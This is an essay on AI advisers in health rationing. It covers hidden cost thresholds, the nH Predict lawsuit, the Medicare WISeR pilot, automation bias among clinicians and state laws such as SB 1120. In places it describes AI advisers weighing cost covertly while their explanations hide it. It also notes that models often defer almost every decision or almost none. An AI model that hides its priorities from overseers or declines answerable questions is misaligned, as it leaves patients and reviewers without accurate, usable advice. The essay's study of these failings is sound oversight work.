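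A simpler way to respect Coast's point is for the hospital to publish its threshold, record it in the advice, and leave the doctor to judge when a frightened patient wants to hear about it. This keeps the kindness in implicit rationing, but the rule is public and the patient can always ask about it.

The argument from *Tragic Choices* depends on the choice staying hidden, which is hard to ensure with software. Anyone with access to an AI adviser can give it the same case repeatedly, changing one fact each time, whereas a jury disperses after its verdict and cannot be asked to decide again. An auditor, a journalist or a court will eventually work out the implied threshold, and the public will learn of the price and its concealment at the same time.

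An AI adviser can apply the same unstated threshold to every patient, a problem that hardly arises with doctors because their thresholds differ. Suppose a treatment costs £20,000 per QALY, and doctors' private thresholds are spread evenly between £10,000 and £40,000. Two-thirds of the doctors will offer it, and a patient refused by one of the others can try another doctor. If all the doctors follow one adviser, no patient gets the treatment when the adviser's implied threshold is £18,000, and every patient gets it when the threshold is £22,000. Nobody would have chosen that threshold, yet a software update could move it by £4,000 overnight and change access for a whole country. The doctors might not notice, because language models' priorities often don't show in their explanations.

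### nH Predict and UnitedHealth

The best-known allegation of hidden cost control by an algorithm concerns Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. UnitedHealth, the largest insurer in that market, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how many days of care elderly patients would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Potter (2026), a prominent critic of the industry, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the tool bases its estimate on a comparison with a database of about six million other patients. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built the tool and also supplied it to Humana, another large insurer.

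The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the complaint, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped because of the algorithm. His family paid for nearly a year more, until he died.

A predicted stay of 19 days looks like a clinical fact and contains no price, but it can work as a cost limit, depending on how the insurer uses it. Journalists at STAT, a health news site, obtained internal documents showing that naviHealth had set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 19-day prediction, 1% is less than five hours. If the documents are accurate, the managers' target turned a forecast into something close to a limit, and testing the algorithm alone would not have revealed this.

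No one can infer from the prediction how much the insurer was willing to pay for health, either. Suppose ten more days of care cost $6,000. That is $60,000 per QALY, well below the usual American thresholds, if the care prevents a decline worth 0.1 QALYs, but $600,000 per QALY if it adds only 0.01. The tool doesn't distinguish between these patients because it predicts how long people stay, not how much their health benefits. Past stays also probably reflect what insurers agreed to cover, so a tool that learned from them may reproduce old coverage limits as if they were medical needs.

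The widely quoted "90% error rate" comes from the lawsuit and covers only denials that patients appealed. The complaint alleges that about 90% of those denials were reversed and that only 0.2% of patients appealed. Potter gives comparable figures for all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023, when insurers refused 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests for advance approval.

| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Overturned denials as a share of all denials |
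|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | About 90% | Under 0.2% |
| All Medicare Advantage plans, 2023 | About 12% | Over 80% | About 10% |

The last column gives the only error rate that the appeals establish, and it is a minimum. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the unchallenged denials may have been correct more often. But many of the patients were old, ill and unable to fight an insurer, so wrong denials may also have gone unchallenged. Under the alleged figures, 99.8% of the denials were never reviewed, so the true error rate could be almost anything.

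UnitedHealth says the lawsuit has no merit. It has said that nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions and only helps inform families and carers about the care a patient may need. It has also said that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let two go ahead, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both rely on plan documents in which the insurer told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge did not decide whether the allegations are true. The insurer has since had to hand over internal information, and the case was still in progress in late September 2026, when Humana was defending a similar suit. Even if the plaintiffs win, the court may decide only who was supposed to make the decisions, and not whether the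 limit on care was reasonable.

### WISeR and its contractors' pay

In the Medicare pilot WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), private companies use AI to review requests. It began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, each with its own contractor. GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's auditors, describes the procedure.

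A doctor who wants to give an epidural steroid injection, for example, can ask for approval first. If the contractor agrees, Medicare will generally pay. If it doesn't, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. A doctor can also treat the patient without asking, but then the contractor reviews the claim before Medicare pays. If Medicare denies a claim, the usual appeals process applies.

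CMS says WISeR doesn't change what Medicare covers, and that the contractors only check requests against existing rules. By this account, the reviews ignore cost-effectiveness. But CMS pays the contractors a share of the money Medicare doesn't spend, up to 20% according to *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026). The companies that usually process Medicare's claims are reimbursed only for the cost of their reviews. Critics suspect that the contractors' pay formula lets cost influence decisions that are officially about medical need.

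A contractor loses its payment for a refusal if the patient wins an appeal, and poor quality scores reduce its other payments by 5 to 10%, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the programme. A simple example suggests that these safeguards are weak. Suppose a contractor earns 20% of the price of each $1,000 injection that Medicare doesn't pay for. A hundred justified refusals bring in $20,000. If the contractor adds 50 unjustified ones, loses five of them on appeal and takes the full 10% cut on all its remaining payments, it earns 145 × $180, or $26,100. The extra refusals stop being profitable only if doctors get at least 39 of the 50 reversed, on appeal or by resubmitting.

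An incentive to refuse care doesn't prove that anyone acted on it. The records do show that the programme started badly. One request waited 83 days for an answer that CMS says should take three. According to Hanson, CMS sent warning letters to four of the six contractors between January and March. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, and Arizona's had sent no letters. CMS told Virtix Health, the contractor in Washington, that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. The warning letters don't show that patients lost care they needed, but doctors in Ohio complained to CMS that patients were crying in pain while they waited.

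The number of refusals is uncertain. EFF says that two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more than it approved. Terzo counts 5,944 denials for two contractors. Both rely on the roughly 1,000 pages that CMS released because of the lawsuit, so either they are counting different things or one of them is wrong. Olsen (2026), in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, reported that members of Congress had asked CMS for more data, including how many decisions had been overturned, but no such figures seem to have come out.

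Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, made the opposite kind of error. It warned CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready, and said it would approve every request automatically until it was. Patients with the same condition could therefore face strict review in Washington and none in Ohio, even though the programme officially applied the same coverage rules in both states.

The contractors blame most of the trouble on a rushed start. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* says its average response time fell from almost nine days to about half a day by the eleventh week. It also says most refusals result from incomplete paperwork, and that its AI can approve a request but can't refuse one. This last safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because an AI that approves some requests and passes the rest to a clinician still chooses whose records get a sceptical reading.

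CMS could test the critics' suspicion with data it already has. If cost plays no part in the reviews, contractors should refuse expensive procedures no more often than cheap ones that meet the coverage rules equally well. A contractor that earns 20% of the savings makes $200 from refusing a $1,000 injection and $6,000 from refusing a $30,000 nerve stimulator. If the refusal rate for such comparable requests rose with price, that would be good evidence of a hidden trade-off. CMS could also rerun the AI on the same records with only the price changed.

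GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it, rejecting the Department of Health and Human Services' argument that the notice launching WISeR was only guidance. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the programme, but that bill stalled. The temporary law that keeps the programme running expires on 11 December 2026. CMS has delayed reviews of two procedures, including deep brain stimulation. A 2025 planning document lists cancer treatment and MRI scans among possible later additions.

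### The four accountability questions

When an adviser doesn't mention cost-effectiveness, it is hard to tell who set the trade-off between cost and benefit. If the adviser ignores cost, nobody did, and other patients lose care that the money could have bought. If it secretly weighs cost, the trade-off may come from its training data, its instructions, or a target for the staff who use it. A cost-blind adviser has one good use, which is to help a doctor decide whether a drug that NICE has already recommended suits a particular patient. That adviser shouldn't apply a threshold again. The hospital should say in writing that it ignores cost, and should check that it does.

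When an adviser doesn't mention cost-effectiveness, the people affected can't see the trade-off unless someone forces its disclosure. Only a lawsuit revealed how much a poor quality score costs a WISeR contractor. Even after that, EFF says little is known about how the contractors' AI works or what data it learned from. Hospitals in Washington state told their hospital association that refusals often lacked a clear rationale, according to a report from Senator Cantwell's office.

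A patient can still appeal against a silent adviser's recommendation, and the Medicare Advantage figures suggest that she will often win. But she can argue only about her diagnosis or paperwork. If the obstacle is a limit of £18,000 per QALY, better medical evidence may not help, and her doctor could resubmit the request several times without learning why it was refused. Patients who lose care because a cost-blind adviser recommends too much still have no decision to appeal against.

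When nobody has written down the trade-off between cost and health, it is easy to shift responsibility for it. UnitedHealth points to Medicare's criteria, and WISeR's contractors point to CMS's rules, while GAO found that CMS had in effect transferred decisions to the contractors. CMS can withhold contractors' pay, and it could threaten to do so over a late website in Ohio because the contract set a date for it. But a regulator would have to find out what trade-off a contractor was making before it could correct it.

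## Deferring the trade-off to people or institutions

An adviser that doesn't mention cost can still end up making the trade-off between cost and health without anyone's authority. Deferral is meant to prevent this by leaving the trade-off to a person or institution entitled to make it. The adviser can follow a ruling that an institution has published, such as NICE guidance. It can also give a committee or clinician the calculations at several thresholds and let them choose, or it can decline to advise.

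### Following a published ruling

Suppose a doctor asks whether her patient can have a drug that NICE has recommended for people with his condition. The adviser only has to find the guidance, check whether the patient meets its criteria and report the result. A committee has already weighed the cost, after hearing from companies and patients, and the adviser has no good reason to weigh it again. Where such a ruling exists, following it is the best form of deferral for decisions about one patient.

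Usually there is no official ruling for an AI adviser to defer to. NICE evaluates only about 70 medicines a year, and much of what a hospital does, from physiotherapy to deciding how long people stay on a ward, never goes through an appraisal. Without a ruling, a language model may reason from the nearest one it knows. That would have gone wrong for HIV prevention, because NICE recommended cabotegravir but its committee rejected lenacapavir, a similar injection, in draft guidance. An adviser should report when it finds no ruling or only a draft.

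Rulings also go out of date. NICE does not routinely reopen refusals, so a 2024 refusal at £33,000 per QALY still stands even though that figure is now within NICE's threshold range. The adviser should report the refusal with its date and the range that applied then, so that the doctor can see it rests on an old standard.

### Treatment A at several thresholds

A committee that has to decide on treatment A without a ruling needs figures more than a verdict. The adviser could give it this table, which doesn't set a threshold. The last two columns show the chance that treatment A produces a net gain in health, first if the estimated benefit of 0.4 QALYs has a standard error of 0.05, and then if weaker evidence raises the standard error to 0.2.

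| Threshold (per QALY) | Net health benefit per patient | Net QALYs per 1,000 patients | Chance of a net gain, strong evidence | Chance of a net gain, weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £15,000 | −0.40 | −400 | Under 1% | 2% |
| £20,000 | −0.20 | −200 | Under 1% | 16% |
| £25,000 | −0.08 | −80 | 5% | 34% |
| £30,000 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| £35,000 | +0.06 | +57 | 87% | 61% |
| £50,000 | +0.16 | +160 | Over 99% | 79% |

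Each of the last two columns, plotted on a graph, is a cost-effectiveness acceptability curve. To draw one for a real drug, an analyst runs the economic model thousands of times. In each run, the computer picks a value for every uncertain input, such as how long the benefit lasts, from the range consistent with the evidence. The analyst then calculates the share of runs with a positive net health benefit at each threshold.

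For treatment A, both curves pass through 50% at £30,000, but the one based on strong evidence is much steeper. The curve based on weak evidence never reaches 100%, however high the threshold, because there is a 2% chance that treatment A does no good.

The curve shows how far the committee can trust the evidence at each threshold, but not which threshold to use or how large the gains and losses are. Suppose another £12,000 treatment has a 40% chance of adding 1.2 QALYs per patient and a 60% chance of adding only 0.1. At £25,000 per QALY it has to add 0.48 QALYs to break even, so the curve shows a 40% chance of a net gain. Its average benefit is 0.54 QALYs, so on average it does slightly more good than harm. A committee that saw only the probability might refuse it, so the adviser should print the net health benefit as well.

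The choice of rows influences the decision. Treatment A loses health in every row of a table with thresholds of £15,000, £20,000 and £25,000, but in none if the thresholds are £30,000, £50,000 and £70,000. A committee that settled on the middle row would refuse treatment A with the first table and fund it with the second, and its members could sincerely believe they had decided for themselves.

The hospital can limit this by fixing the rows in advance, using the same rows for every treatment, and labelling each row's source. The adviser should also print the break-even threshold, here £30,000, because it doesn't depend on which rows are chosen.

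### Declining to advise

AI advisers should not make recommendations on some questions, such as whether a particular patient deserves £12,000 of treatment. They also should not give an estimate when they have no usable figures, because a made-up estimate would be worse than none.

Declining has consequences, though, because the hospital's current policy continues until somebody decides. If the hospital doesn't yet offer treatment A, patients go without it. If it already does, it keeps paying for it, and at £25,000 per QALY, every thousand patients treated mean a net loss of 80 QALYs. An adviser that always declines helps with neither problem, and a busy manager will probably ask another chatbot that will answer.

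The hospital also cannot rely on the language model to decide when to decline a question. In experiments, models deferred nearly every decision or hardly any, depending on the model and the prompt. The adviser's specification should list the questions the adviser must decline and name the person or committee that will take each one. A refusal is still of some use if it tells the user whom to ask and when, such as the medicines committee, which meets on Thursday.

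### Do clinicians overrule AI advice?

Deferral to people works only if they decide for themselves. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. One useful measure of it, cited in the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), is how often people abandon their own correct judgement for a wrong one from the machine.

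*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

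Doctors who got the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole difference came from the three cases with flawed advice, they scored about 28 points lower on those cases. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70% of doctors in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician.

Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI helped them correct 110 wrong answers but led them to abandon 23 right ones, so it was worth having on balance.

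In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors gave up their own answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the AI's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. These numbers are small, and the doctors judged the sources themselves, so those who already found the AI's answer persuasive may have been readier to see support for it. Still, an adviser with an old copy of NICE's manual would mislead a committee in the same way, because it could cite a real document for its outdated range.

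Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly and the most experienced 82.3%. On the 12 with wrong suggestions, those figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. The results may not apply to software in daily use, however, because the AI product didn't exist and the error rate in those 40 suggestions was high.

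Showing the AI's reasoning doesn't reliably help. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Warnings about particular answers seem to work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors were also told how accurate the model was on a standard test, and saw a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest.

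A traffic light like this could help a committee spot a wrong price or an exaggerated benefit, but it can't check the trade-off. If three language models all rate £30,000 as a fair price for a QALY, their agreement reflects their training and isn't evidence about whether the NHS should pay it.

One trial in ordinary practice found no sign of the problem. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot, and a classifier could hardly tell them apart. The researchers regard this as strong evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's output. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the doctors mostly agreed, and the comparison doesn't show what doctors do when the advice is wrong.

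None of these studies involved a price. I suspect deference would be worse in rationing, because a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may find out when the patient fails to improve, but a committee that accepts a poor trade-off has no similar way to find out. Checking is also harder, because verifying treatment A's ICER means rerunning an economic model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

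Insurers and health services don't seem to publish how often their reviewers overrule AI recommendations. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, write that concrete evidence on how well AI tools work in insurance "remains scarce". A published rate would still be hard to interpret without knowing how often the software is wrong. Reviewers who overrule 2% of recommendations may be catching every error if the software is wrong 2% of the time, but they are missing at least nine errors in ten if it is wrong 20% of the time.

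A hospital can test whether its reviewers catch bad advice by adding test cases to their queue, such as one that recommends treatment A at £120,000 as good value, and counting how many they catch. It must remove these cases before they affect a patient. It can also ask reviewers to record a provisional decision before they see the advice. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study did this and still abandoned 17 of their 48 correct answers, so it doesn't solve the problem, but the record lets an auditor see who changed their mind and when.

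### What doctors and the public accept

The Institute for Health Policy and Leadership (2025) reports that 61% of American doctors fear insurers' unregulated use of AI is leading to more refusals when doctors request advance approval for a treatment.

There is less evidence about the public. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, notes that public anger about insurers' refusals is high, but people may be angry at the refusal or the insurer's motives and not much concerned about the software. Politicians have acted as if voters want a human in charge. California's Senate passed the bill that became SB 1120 by 37 votes to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1120*, 2024).

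A health service surveying its patients about what they would accept should ask separately about software that does calculations for a committee, software that recommends and software that decides, because someone might welcome the first and be appalled by the last. The survey should also explain that money spent on one patient is unavailable for others, since people in NICE's workshops changed their views once they understood this.

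### SB 1120 and similar laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) covers health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to decide whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

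The law also requires the software to use the patient's own clinical information and forbids it from basing its determination solely on group data. The insurer must periodically review the software's performance and let the state inspect the software. The insurer must also clearly explain any refusal, including the criteria used, and its letter to the treating doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The state can fine a health plan that breaks these rules, and a wilful violation is a crime.

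This would stop an insurer from letting software refuse treatment A for a patient just because its average ICER is £30,000. But the law is about medical necessity and doesn't mention cost-effectiveness, so a clinician could make the same refusal with cost in mind and call it clinical. The law also lets software approve requests on its own. In a system with a fixed budget, that would leave no human check on approvals that displace other patients' care.

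Other states have followed. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) lists four that passed laws in 2025 to stop insurers from using AI to refuse care. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* lists seven more laws on insurers' use of AI.

State laws and bills differ in what they require of the human reviewer. Utah's law, in force from January 2027, requires the reviewer's independent medical judgement and makes insurers publish their approval and denial figures, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*. An Oklahoma bill would require a professional to review each determination, but a reviewer could agree with the software every time and still comply. Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance Decisions* points out that the bill neither requires independent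 judgement nor forbids relying on the AI's output.

State laws also fail to cover many patients. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that most Americans with employer insurance are in plans the employer funds itself, which federal law generally exempts from state insurance rules. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws, which might include these.

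No published evaluation seems to show whether SB 1120 has changed how many patients get care, or which ones. The nearest evidence comes from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, where a clinician must also review every denial. A JAMA study by Neprash and Barnett, as summarised by Levin-Scherz, found that in the first six months use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states, and use of other targeted procedures by about 20%. The reviews probably caused the drop, because use of procedures that CMS had planned to include but never did didn't change significantly.

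Care can therefore fall sharply even when a clinician must review denials. The study can't show whether the clinicians exercised judgement or just signed, because every pilot state had the same rule. It also can't show whether the care that patients missed would have helped them. The effect faded between the first and second quarters, perhaps because doctors learned how to fill in the requests.

Mello and colleagues worry about a "toothless human-in-the-loop". They argue that if AI gathers the evidence and writes the summary, reviewers may start with a fixed idea of the right answer. They want insurers to confirm that a medical professional assesses complex requests without seeing an AI-written summary or an AI recommendation to refuse. Such a review would use up most of the time that the software saves, but it deals with the problem more directly than requiring a reviewer's signature does.

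### The four accountability questions

When an AI adviser follows NICE guidance, it is easy to see who set the trade-off. When the adviser gives a committee the calculations, the committee sets the trade-off, perhaps without noticing, so the committee should record which row of the table it relied on and why. When the adviser declines to advise, whoever acts next sets the trade-off, or possibly nobody does.

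People can read a published ruling that affects them, and a hospital can publish the committee's table and reasons. Those affected can see much less of a conversation between a doctor and an adviser unless the hospital keeps a record.

Appellants can easily check the arithmetic and dispute any figure in it. They can't rerun a committee's deliberation with one fact changed, as they could with software, so they depend on the committee's written reasons. They should also be able to rerun the AI adviser, in case its summary of the evidence was slanted.

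When an AI adviser defers to a named person, she may have to answer for a trade-off that the software in effect made, even though deferral appears to give the clearest answer about who is responsible. Suppose a reviewer has to get through 60 proposed refusals in a day. The software has picked the cases and written the summaries. She can agree with one click, but has to write a justification if she disagrees. Her name and telephone number go on the letter, but a patient who rings her will reach someone who never chose the limit on care and can't change it.

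The law may not help a clinician much. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 California's governor vetoed AB 2575, a bill on protection for clinicians who override decision-support software and on their responsibility when they don't.

A hospital can check whether its reviewers make their own decisions by giving two groups the same test files, with the AI adviser's recommendation shown as "fund" to one group and "refuse" to the other. If the decisions mostly follow the recommendation, the adviser is making the trade-off. The hospital's board and the supplier should then be accountable for it until reviewers have time to check the figures and can disagree without being penalised.
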